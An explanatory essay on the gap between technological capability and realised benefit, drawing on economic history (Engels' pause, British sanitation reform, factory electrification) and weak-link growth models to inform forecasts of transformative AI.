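# Why better technology does not always bring better outcomes: historical cases and what they imply for forecasts of transformative AI

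## What capability, absorption and outcome mean, and a simple model

Economists, historians and sociologists have long studied the gap between what a technology can do and what people gain from it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now holds about 100 million times as many transistors, the small switches that carry out its arithmetic, as people had at their disposal in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can quickly invert a matrix, a routine step in statistics and engineering, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

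Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Over half a century that rate multiplies income by about 2.7, which looks small beside 100 million. But few people would expect output to rise in proportion to transistors, and the transistor figure itself varies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give 50 million for a single chip. Computers may also have contributed to growth even though its rate stayed steady. In a talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raised the possibility that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet kept growth from slowing down.

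### Terms

Capability is what a technology can do under good conditions, and at what cost. Absorption is the set of changes in skills, organisation, rules and infrastructure that turn a capability into a result people value. The outcome is the result that matters in a given case, such as wages, lifespan, learning, cures or output per hour. For the desktop computer, transistor count is part of capability. Training staff, redesigning office procedures and laying network cable are part of absorption, and the outcome might be the hours an insurance office needs to settle a claim.

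Absorptive capacity is how much new capability an organisation or society can put to good use in a given time. Because it is a rate, a society that can absorb a slowly improving technology may be unable to keep up with one that improves fast.

Whether a technology seems to have brought much benefit can depend on which outcome is considered. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) predicts modest effects on growth over that period, but says that better health from AI-assisted research could matter more to people than growth. Outcomes can also be hard to measure. National accounts may understate gains from AI that come as saved time or better quality, according to work by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) reviews.

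A general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions; electricity is the usual example. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among users and the growth in how intensively they use it. Both parts matter because a firm with one computer and a firm that runs on computers each count as one adopter. The second firm has also made complementary investments, which are the spending on training, redesign and infrastructure without which a technology yields little. Reorganisation usually lags behind first adoption, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes. Economists call the resulting dip and later rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

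Growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Economists calculate it by subtracting the growth of capital and the growth of labour, each multiplied by its share of income, from the growth of output. In American private business the shares average 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour. If output there grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, TFP growth is 3 − 1.05 − 0.65 = 1.3 percent. Actual TFP growth averaged 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, in the figures that Jones and Tonetti use. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes the effects of better machines and better management as well as measurement errors.

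Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition refers to effects, a system could do well on every test of skill without yet being transformative. Forecasters therefore also have to work out how a system's skills would lead to those effects. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes this step explicit with a model that takes possible paths of AI capability up to 2030 and derives a path for GDP, wages and unemployment from each.

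### From cultural lag to absorptive capacity

The American sociologist William Ogburn described the gap in 1922 and called it cultural lag. He distinguished material culture, such as houses, factories and machines, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and beliefs through which people adjust to material culture. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows, sometimes decades later.

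Ogburn's most detailed case was industrial accidents. Under the common law, an American worker hurt by a machine had to sue for compensation, and the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk or that the worker or a workmate had been careless. Ogburn judged that the growth of machine industry had made these rules inadequate by sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states did not have workmen's compensation laws, under which injured workers were paid almost automatically, until around 1915, and he put the lag at about half a century.

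The starting date is Ogburn's estimate. Nobody had counted early accidents, so he inferred them from coal and iron output, railway mileage and the number of industrial workers. His explanation of the delay is more useful. The idea was already available to Americans, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. But many state legislatures met only every two years, which slowed the spread of any law. More important, the workers who needed the change were one group among many, while employers and taxpayers stood to pay for it. That last cause is a conflict of interest, and it can stop a society from adjusting even when it is able to, because the people with power would lose by it.

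Education was the cause that Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, put at the centre. These two economists distinguished the theoretical level of technology, meaning the level that would prevail if every new technique spread at once, from the level in practice. They wrote the link between the two as

rate of change of A = Φ(h) × (T − A)

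where T is the theoretical level, A is the level in practice, h is the education of the people in a position to innovate, and Φ is a number that rises with h. Practice thus improves faster when there is more unused knowledge to draw on and when people are better able to draw on it. If T grows at a steady rate λ, the relative gap (T − A)/A settles at λ/Φ(h).

Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier advances by 2 percent a year and Φ is 0.1. The best available technology then stays 20 percent ahead of the technology in use. If the frontier speeds up to 10 percent a year while education stays the same, the gap widens until the best available technology is twice as good as the technology in use. Growth in the technology in use eventually rises from 2 percent to 10 percent a year too, but takes about five years to pass 6 percent. In this model, poor absorption lowers the level of technology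 in use and delays any speed-up, but it does not permanently reduce growth.

Nelson and Phelps drew their evidence from American agriculture, where farmers with more schooling tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. They argued that these farmers could better tell promising ideas from bad ones, so adoption was less risky for them, while a farmer with little schooling was prudent to wait and see how the neighbours fared. They conceded that part of the correlation may be spurious, because prosperous and progressive families could also afford more education.

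Twenty years later, the economic historian Abramovitz (1986) applied the question to whole countries in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*. He examined the widely held hypothesis that poorer countries should grow faster than richer ones because they can copy the leaders' techniques. A century of data on today's industrial countries supported it only in part, since convergence was markedly strong only in the first 25 years after the Second World War. He argued that a backward country can exploit the leaders' technology only if its "social capability" is sufficiently developed. Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky had coined the phrase to describe the social and political institutions behind Japan's post-war growth. Possible measures include years of schooling, managerial experience and the quality of the financial system, but Abramovitz admitted that no one knew how to measure many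 elements of social capability.

The best-known definition of "absorptive capacity" comes from research on firms. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one of their examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. A firm likewise becomes better able to use other people's research by doing some of its own, running production lines or sending staff for technical training.

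They also argue that a firm's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' abilities, because information has to get from the person who first encounters it to the person who can use it. A specialist who follows the outside literature is of little help if colleagues cannot understand what the specialist passes on. Capacity is also cumulative, so a firm that neglects a field early may later be unable to judge developments there or catch up. AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity*, a summary of the paper, describes regressions that relate research spending as a share of sales to surveyed technological opportunities, with results broadly as expected. This test is narrower than the theory, because it bears on firms' incentive to build absorptive capacity and does not measure how much of it they have.

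Over 10,000 publications cited the idea of absorptive capacity in its first two decades, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*. Scholars also extended it from firms to nations, as they did with the broader idea of capabilities. Fagerberg and Srholec (2020), in *Capabilities, Competitiveness, Nations*, treat Abramovitz's social capability as the broad version of the national concept and technological capability as a narrower one. More recently, Tran (2026) draws on absorptive capacity in a review, *Who Can Change Course?*, to ask how states turn data centres, chips and research talent into public services they can control and correct.

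The idea of absorptive capacity fits states less well than firms. A firm's managers can, at least in principle, set one goal and reorganise around it, whereas public decisions about technology, as Tran observes, span institutions with disputed purposes and unequal power. Using the term also risks circular reasoning. If the only sign of low absorptive capacity in a country is that a technology brought it little benefit, then low absorptive capacity cannot also be the explanation. The term helps explain a disappointing result only where someone can observe the missing skills, rules or equipment separately from that result.

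### The weak-link model

None of these accounts quantifies the loss when one part of a process improves and the rest does not. Economists model this with a production function, a formula that relates output to the work that goes into it. The relevant version treats every product as the result of many tasks, none of which can be left out. Michael Kremer developed a well-known model of this kind in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose rubber seals, the O-rings, turned brittle in the cold. Jones (2025) restates a related, earlier point by the economist William Baumol, that growth is limited by what is essential but hard to improve, however well we do everything else.

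Jones and Tonetti write output Y, in the simplest case, as

Y = [ Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and Σ means adding up over all tasks. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the price of one task relative to the rest raises its relative use by only about 5 percent. Below 1, every task is essential. If all tasks but one became infinitely abundant, output would equal the amount of the remaining task and could go no higher. A task that limits output in this way is a weak link.

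To work with cost shares, it helps to write the same function in terms of changes:

new output ÷ old output = [ Σ sᵢ × xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here sᵢ is task i's initial share of total cost, and xᵢ is the factor by which the amount of that task done has grown. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the right-hand side becomes 1 ÷ Σ(sᵢ/xᵢ).

A hypothetical statistical office spends 20 percent of its budget on computation and 80 percent on designing surveys, interviewing people and interpreting the answers. If computation becomes ten times more productive and nothing else changes, output rises by about 22 percent, to 1 ÷ (0.2/10 + 0.8) = 1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22 times the old level. If computation becomes infinitely productive, the first term disappears and output rises by 25 percent, to 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the old level. The further gain is only about three percentage points because,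 after the tenfold improvement, nearly all the remaining cost is in the survey work.

This calculation assumes that each task keeps the staff and money it had before. If the office can move them freely, it can shift resources from computation to surveys and interpretation as computation becomes more productive. Output then rises by about 34 percent when computation becomes ten times more productive. With infinitely productive computation, the 20 percent of the budget once spent on it is all free for other work, and output rises by about 56 percent. The machines are the same in both versions, so the difference between 25 and 56 percent comes entirely from reorganisation, which here is what absorption means.

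Much depends on the elasticity. The table gives the rise in output for the same office, with every task keeping its original resources.

| Elasticity of substitution | Computation 10 times more productive | Computation infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 25% |
| 1 | 58% | no upper limit |
| 2 | 105% | no upper limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 180% | no upper limit |

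When the elasticity is 1 or higher, abundance in one task can make up for scarcity in the others. If the office could replace interviews with computation, it would compute more and interview less, and no single task would cap its output. Much disagreement about the effects of a new technology is about whether what it makes abundant can replace what remains scarce.

Indirect evidence suggests that the elasticity is below 1. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3, drawing on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. These range from 0.3, the mean in a survey of many studies, to 0.7, the top of another study's range. In their model, such estimates are an upper bound on the elasticity because they also reflect switching tasks from people to machines. The share of income in American private business that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen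 to about 3 percent, while computing power kept multiplying. This fall is consistent with an elasticity below 1, which should make the share shrink because the falling price outweighs growing use. Other forces could also have lowered the share.

When an input makes up a small share of the economy, even an unlimited supply of it brings only a small gain. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and Jones calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. For larger shares, the gain depends more on the elasticity. Conversable Economist relays an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all economic inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. In the formula above, with resources held in place, an elasticity of about 0.2 gives that result, while an elasticity of 0.5 would double output.

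The model also suggests that most past productivity gains came from extending machines to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines but had never used them for tasks that people still did by hand in 1950. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon brings little further gain, because the remaining tasks limit output. The estimate is fragile, since it relies on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They also label the paper preliminary.

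The model's list of tasks never changes, a simplification that matters for general-purpose technologies. The model can treat a GPS-guided tractor as a new way of doing an old task, tilling the soil, but it has no natural place for a product that nobody had imagined before. Jones and Tonetti tried a version with new products and report many of the same predictions, but they leave that version to future research. Readers who think a technology's main value lies in wholly new goods have reason to treat the small numbers above with caution.

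### Late benefits, missing benefits and early harm

A technology that works well can still disappoint because its benefit comes late. In the statistical office, this happens when computation improves at once but survey design takes twenty years to catch up. Output rises a little at first, then keeps rising as the slower tasks improve or managers move staff to them.

The benefit may also never come. The slow tasks may never improve, perhaps because no one knows how to improve them or because the people in charge have no reason to try. Or the technology may have made something plentiful that was never scarce, so that even an infinite supply adds almost nothing. Until a late benefit arrives, it looks the same in the statistics as one that will never come. To tell them apart, we have to know what the weak link is and whether anyone is working on it.

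Harm can also arrive before the benefit, or fall on people who never share in it. In Ogburn's example, factories raised output, but for decades before the law changed, injured workers and their families bore much of the cost of accidents. Economists use the term externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a chimney.

The weak-link model covers late and missing benefits but not early harm. Its only result is output, so an injury or a polluted street counts only if it reduces the amount of some task. The model can still be used to estimate the damage once a link breaks. Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even while they slow its benefits, because an attacker needs to damage only one link, for example by hacking the financial system. In the office example, ten times more computation raises output by 22 percent, whereas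 cutting computation to one tenth lowers output by 64 percent. The formula does not show who would cause such a loss, who would bear it, or whether those who profit from the technology have any reason to prevent it.

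## Factories and towns in Britain, 1780 to 1900

Britain was the first country to industrialise and the first in which most people lived in towns. From the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made yarn cheap, ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke made from coal, and steam engines drove pumps and mills, then railways and ships. Factory jobs multiplied, but housing, water supply, sewers and town government did not keep pace, and workers' health suffered well before their wages rose. Workers had little power to bargain over pay, because trade unions were illegal until 1824 and most working men could not vote before 1867.

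The same series of inventions could help a group of workers and then ruin them. *A New Industrial Revolution* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts that cheap yarn made cloth cheaper and raised demand for it, so hand-loom weavers at first earned more. Then power looms took over weaving. In the 1840s, the German socialist Friedrich Engels found hand-loom weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages.

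### Engels' pause

Engels believed that workers in general had gained nothing from decades of rising output. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared modern estimates of British GDP with Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' earnings, adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and the real wage by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Over the whole period, output per worker multiplied by about 2.8 and the real wage by 2.5, so most of the gap had closed by 1900, though someone who started work in 1800 would have seen little of that recovery.

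Allen's annual growth rates for shorter periods place the pause mainly in the three decades after 1800.

| Period | Output per worker | Total factor productivity | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.94% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.89% | 1.61% |

Allen calculates profits as what remains of GDP after wages and land rents. On that basis, capital's share of national income rose from about 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent by the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent. The rate of profit rose from near 10 percent to above 20 percent.

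Allen's explanation centres on a shortage of capital. New techniques required mills and machines, and each new job in a town also required housing and streets. Labour could not easily replace capital, and Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2 in 1810. When invention sped up after 1800, buildings and machines became scarce relative to the work people could now do with them, so owners of capital earned more while wages stood still.

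The high profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come from profits and rents. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 percent of their income and landlords 13.8 percent. At those rates, savings come to 6.7 percent of national income if labour, capital and land receive 60, 20 and 20 percent of it, roughly as in the late eighteenth century. With shares of 50, 40 and 10 percent, closer to those of the 1850s, savings come to 9.2 percent. By mid-century the capital stock was growing fast enough to match the new techniques, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

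A simulation of this model reproduces both phases. Allen fitted it to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so matching the overall shift from labour to capital is weak evidence for the model, but matching the timing in between is a fair test. When he removes population growth, the pause disappears, because the country no longer has to house and equip millions of extra workers. The model leaves out bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high until 1846. Its good fit means a pause could have happened without them, though they may have made the real one worse.

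### The dispute over wages

The economic historian Gregory Clark reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Allen, Clark finds that manual workers' real incomes rose much more than output per person. Clark uses a different index of consumer prices, which makes real wages grow faster, and a higher estimate of GDP in 1801, which makes output grow more slowly afterwards. He estimates that output per person rose by 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73 percent in the estimate Allen prefers.

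Allen accepts some of Clark's price data but reports that an index made from the best parts of both series stays much closer to Feinstein's. Even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one. On GDP, Allen objects that Clark inferred rents from new leases, which cost more than existing ones during inflation. Three estimates from the time put national income between £204 million and £243 million, and the older figure of £232 million for 1801 fits them well. Allen is a party to this dispute, but the three estimates predate it and count against Clark's revision.

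Measured growth in real wages also depends on which prices are used. Workers care about what their pay will buy, so a cost-of-living index is the right measure of their welfare. Employers compare wages with the prices of what they sell. Suppose money wages rise by 20 percent while the things workers buy become 10 percent more expensive and the things firms sell become 10 percent cheaper. Wages then rise by 9 percent in terms of what workers buy and by 33 percent in terms of what firms sell. Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* finds a gap of this kind. Wages adjusted for consumer prices lagged behind output per worker, but wages adjusted for product prices kept up in the medium term, so labour's share of national income changed little.

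On this reading, workers still gained little, but employers did not receive the difference. In Allen's current-price figures, which allow for such shifts in relative prices, labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, about half the fall in his main series.

The result also depends on the dates chosen. A comparison that begins in 1760 includes four decades when wages grew slightly faster than output. *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (Allen 2005), an earlier version of the argument, covers 1800 to 1840, when output per worker rose by 37 percent while real wages stagnated.

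Commentators have recently used the pause as a warning about AI. Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) that the story is contested at best. He points to debt from the Napoleonic Wars, repeated poor harvests and labour productivity growth of less than 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830, which left little new output for anyone to capture.

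The debt and the harvests could plausibly explain part of the stagnation. The productivity figure is weaker support for Atkinson's case, since Allen's own rates average about 0.45 percent a year over the same period. Slow growth limits how much workers could have gained, but it does not explain why wages failed to rise with the growth that did occur after 1800. Atkinson also cites evidence that labour's share changed little between 1820 and 1870, but that comparison begins 20 years into the stagnation. Overall, the evidence supports a lag of roughly 30 to 40 years in what wages could buy, though it is less certain whether profits absorbed the difference.

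### Death rates in the towns

Real wages do not measure the danger of living near the mills. Around 1841, life expectancy at birth was between 25 and 26 years in Liverpool and Manchester, compared with about 40 nationally, according to Szreter and Mooney (1998) in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*. They estimated an average of 29 to 30 years for towns of more than 100,000 people in the 1830s and 1840s, and argued that conditions had worsened sharply in fast-growing northern towns.

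The low averages mainly reflect deaths in early childhood. Official death rates for 1838 to 1844 imply that about 47 percent of children born in central Liverpool died before the age of five, compared with 44 percent in Manchester and 34 percent in Birmingham. A contemporary review of the *First and Second Reports of the Commissioners* on large towns exaggerated when it claimed that more than half of all children born in these towns died before that age.

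It is harder to establish whether the towns became deadlier as industry grew. Davenport (2020) notes in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* that the life expectancy estimate for the 1830s relied on Glasgow alone. The Liverpool figure came from a single year of deaths, and the Manchester figure covered only the most urban parts of its district. Using seven years of data and whole districts, she estimates life expectancy at 27 years in Liverpool and 28 in Manchester. The average across seven large towns was 33 years in 1838–44 and still 33 in the 1860s. Szreter and Mooney contested her conclusions, and she defended them in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*.

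Davenport finds that deaths among children aged one to four rose in the 1830s not only in industrial villages but also in remote Devon parishes and in Stockholm, which was hardly growing. She attributes much of the rise to a more virulent form of scarlet fever, which caused 13 to 15 percent of deaths at those ages in England and Wales from the 1850s to the 1870s.

Towns had also been worse before the factories. In London in the middle of the eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 infants died in their first year, compared with about 236 in Liverpool around 1840. Smallpox inoculation, and later vaccination, helped bring about that improvement. Urban mortality therefore became a large-scale problem mainly because so many more people lived in towns. The urban population rose from 4.2 million to 14.0 million between about 1820 and 1870 while national life expectancy stagnated, according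 to *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*. If life expectancy is 45 years in the countryside and 30 in towns, moving 30 percent of the population from the countryside to towns lowers the average by about four and a half years, even if neither place gets any worse.

Historians also use the heights of soldiers and convicts, since poor food and repeated illness in childhood stunt growth. In several series, men born between about 1825 and 1850 were shorter as adults than those born just before. But recruits and prisoners were not a random sample of the population, and their mix changed with the labour market, so heights add only modest support for the view that living conditions got worse.

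### Why towns built so few sewers

Industry itself could supply much of what the towns lacked. According to a Macmillan history textbook, cheap iron pipes and tile drains made running water and sewerage affordable for poor districts too. Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant who led the campaign for sanitary reform, calculated that flushing sewage away with water would cost less than a twentieth as much as carting it off by hand. Medical knowledge was less advanced than engineering. Chadwick blamed disease on foul air, and a sewer that emptied into a river could contaminate the next town's drinking water. Even so, engineers could have built far more than the towns paid for.

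The first obstacle was an externality. A landlord who drained a courtyard paid the whole bill, while much of the benefit went to neighbours who no longer caught cholera or typhoid from it. Builders therefore rarely provided sewers, and few tenants could afford the higher rent for a house with them, so public authorities had to take on drainage.

In many towns, no single body could take on the whole water and sewer system. Elected councils often shared the work with separate improvement commissioners, who paved and lit the streets, while private companies sold the water. These bodies covered different areas and had different sources of funding. But sewers need enough water to flush them, and a new water supply creates waste water that has to be drained. A council could therefore spend heavily on one part of the system and get little benefit if another body neglected the rest.

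Where a council did have the powers, the people who elected it had to pay for their use through rates, a local tax on the value of property. According to Davenport's summary, Szreter argues that small employers and workers stopped acting together politically between about 1820 and 1850, and that councils in new industrial towns then put low rates ahead of water, housing and vaccination. A shopkeeper with a narrow profit margin would feel a higher rate bill at once, and might not need public water because he already had a decent well.

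Towns also had to borrow, because a waterworks costs a great deal before it serves anyone. A loan needed either an expensive private Act of Parliament or approval from a government department. On a £100,000 scheme, ratepayers would owe £5,000 a year in interest at 5 percent, but £3,500 at 3.5 percent. Chapman's *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* examines whether borrowing costs still deterred towns late in the century. In Allen's account of the wage pause, savings were scarce while capital in industry earned more than 20 percent, and cities were built cheaply.

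### Reform after 1848

Parliament passed the first Public Health Act in 1848, when cholera was again spreading across Britain. The act created a national board of health and gave towns broad authority to build sewers and waterworks. Most places got a local board only if a tenth of the ratepayers asked for one, but the national board could impose one where the yearly death rate exceeded 23 per 1,000. Local opposition remained strong, and Parliament abolished the national board in 1858.

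Later laws dealt more directly with the obstacles. An Act of 1872 assigned every place outside London to a single sanitary authority. The Public Health Act of 1875 then required those authorities to provide adequate sewers and gave them wide powers over water supply, but it still capped a town's sanitary debt at twice the annual assessable value of its property. The Public Works Loan Commissioners, a state lender, offered long loans on terms that many small towns could not get from private lenders.

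The Reform Act of 1867 also gave many urban working men a vote for Parliament, and a law of 1869 made it easier for poorer householders to vote for town councils. Councils spent more on public works such as sewers after fairly small extensions of the vote, but spending fell once more than about half of adult men could vote. A likely reason is that middle-income households wanted public works most, while the rich paid large rate bills and the poor could least spare the money.

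Towns' outstanding loans for infrastructure nevertheless rose more than eightfold between 1851 and 1900. From 1884, when the accounts begin to list debt by purpose, about a quarter of it was for water, another quarter for sewers and about 12 percent for streets. Life expectancy in the seven large towns rose from 33 years in the 1860s to 39 in the 1890s. Manchester gained seven years and Liverpool five, which still left Liverpool at only 30.

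### How many deaths the investment prevented

Scarlet fever also declined after 1870, and diets improved, so the fall in mortality as towns built sewers does not by itself establish that sewers saved lives. The best-known estimate is from Chapman's *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900* (2019). He attributes about 30 percent of the fall in mortality over those years to infrastructure in his basic regressions, and up to 60 percent in a second set.

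Chapman compares towns that invested at different rates. In the 2018 manuscript of the study, one example is a pair of ports, Hull and Sunderland, which had similar life expectancy in the 1860s. By the 1890s Hull was spending about twice as much per head on sanitary works as Sunderland, and life expectancy there was three years higher. The full analysis combines the accounts of about 900 town authorities with death records from about 630 districts, and allows for lasting differences between places.

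Such a comparison may understate the benefit, because towns with worse health had more reason to build. To address this, Chapman predicts each town's investment from its investment in the previous decade and uses only the predicted part, which gives the estimates of 54 to 60 percent. The method works only if earlier investment affects deaths solely through current investment, which is doubtful, as he acknowledges. For example, a town with an active council in the 1870s may also have had better hospitals or housing in the 1880s. An earlier version of the study put the share at 88 percent for 1861 to 1890, which suggests that the estimate is sensitive to the period and the specification.

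Several checks suggest that the effect is real. Investment had no detectable relationship with deaths in childbirth or from violence, which sewers should not affect. It accounted for roughly all of the fall in deaths from cholera, diarrhoea and typhoid after 1871, and for up to 30 percent of the fall in deaths from airborne diseases. From 1871 to 1890 it was associated with fewer deaths in the towns but not in the surrounding countryside, so a national change such as milder scarlet fever cannot easily explain the pattern.

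Outstanding loans are still a crude measure, because a town that pays off its debt keeps its sewers. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022) instead estimates the stock of sewers and waterworks from what towns had spent on them, and matches it to deaths within the same boundaries. Sewers were robustly associated with lower mortality after 1880, and the size of the effect depended on how much the town had invested in water. The estimate that sanitary investment contributed about a third of the overall decline in urban deaths seems well supported, but the estimate of 60 percent depends on an assumption that the data cannot fully test.

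### Institutions, power and capital

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use this history in their book *Power and Progress* (2023) to dispute the belief that better technology eventually benefits everyone. Johnson told Viswanath in the interview *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* that the benefits took 120 years to arrive in Britain, and that improving conditions took a great deal of effort. Acemoglu gave two reasons for the delay. Employers used machines mostly to replace workers, which did little to raise the value of those who remained, and workers had neither legal unions nor the vote.

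The dates fit this claim poorly for wages. Real wages were growing by 0.86 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, before most working men could vote and while unions were legal but weak. In Allen's model, employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output, so the pause in wage growth begins and ends without any change in bargaining power. This is evidence against bargaining power as a necessary cause, but it does not rule it out as a cause, because a model that assumes competitive wages cannot measure what stronger unions would have won. The repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, also a political decision, affected the price of bread.

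The history of sanitation supports Acemoglu and Johnson much better. Pipes and drains were cheap by the 1840s, but life expectancy in the large towns did not improve until the 1870s, after Parliament had begun to change who was responsible for building them and who could vote. Hull and Sunderland had the same technology over the same decades, so technology alone cannot explain any difference in their results. A transfer of power to the poor does not fully explain the improvement either, because councils spent less once more than about half of adult men could vote. Towns also needed a single authority with a duty to act and loans that their ratepayers were willing to repay.

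## Electric motors and computers: productivity gains that came decades late

Reliable electric motors had been on sale since 1885, but productivity in American manufacturing grew slowly until about 1919, when it began to rise fast. An American factory owner in 1900 faced few of the obstacles that had delayed sewers in British towns. He controlled the whole building, needed no vote from ratepayers to alter it, and could keep much of the gain.

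Computers followed a similar path. American businesses bought them in growing numbers through the 1970s and 1980s, but output per hour grew slowly, and growth picked up only after 1995. Economists often cite the two technologies together as evidence that a general-purpose technology takes a long time to raise productivity. The two cases are less alike after growth picked up, because the faster growth associated with computers lasted only about ten years.

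### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most steam-powered factories, a single engine drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and on to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole network turned from morning until night, however few machines were working (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory. A large plant could contain thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and workers spent much of their time oiling, aligning and tightening them.

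The first factories to use electric power usually replaced only the engine. In the 1890s, a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, installed motors in its basement and ran them on electricity from a dam upriver. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could use cheap water power from a distance, but work on the factory floor did not change. For a plant that needed a lot of power and had no such supply nearby, a large steam engine was still cheaper.

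During the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each department its own motor and a short line shaft, an arrangement called group drive. The General Electric works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 workshops. Managers could stop one workshop without stopping the rest and had more freedom in designing the building. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main block, which would have been awkward to power with belts.

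Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was at most about 0.75 percent of those costs. That saving gave an owner whose steam engine still worked little reason to replace it.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, while a shared motor only had to meet the group's average demand plus a margin. Equipping a plant this way usually cost somewhat more, but it let managers place machines in the order work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building, and builders could install lighter roofs and skylights. A growing firm could add a wing without halting production.

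In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised what manufacturers had told him about electric driving. Output had commonly risen by 20 to 30 percent, and sometimes by more, without additional space, machines or workers. A 25 percent rise of this kind cuts labour and equipment costs per unit by a fifth, far more than any saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings who had no comparison group, so they are better evidence of what a good conversion could achieve than of the average result.

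### Why factories took until the 1920s

The economic historian Paul David made this history well known among economists. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) notes that in 1899 electric lighting had reached only 3 percent of American homes, and motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Motors took another two decades to supply more than half of that power. The table uses figures from Devine to show motors' share of drive capacity alongside manufacturing productivity, with both productivity series rescaled to 100 in 1899.

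| Year | Electric share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 electric motors already provided more than half of the drive capacity, but output per hour had risen by only 12 percent over the previous decade. It rose by 72 percent over the next decade. Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing increased even more abruptly, from 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 to 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003).

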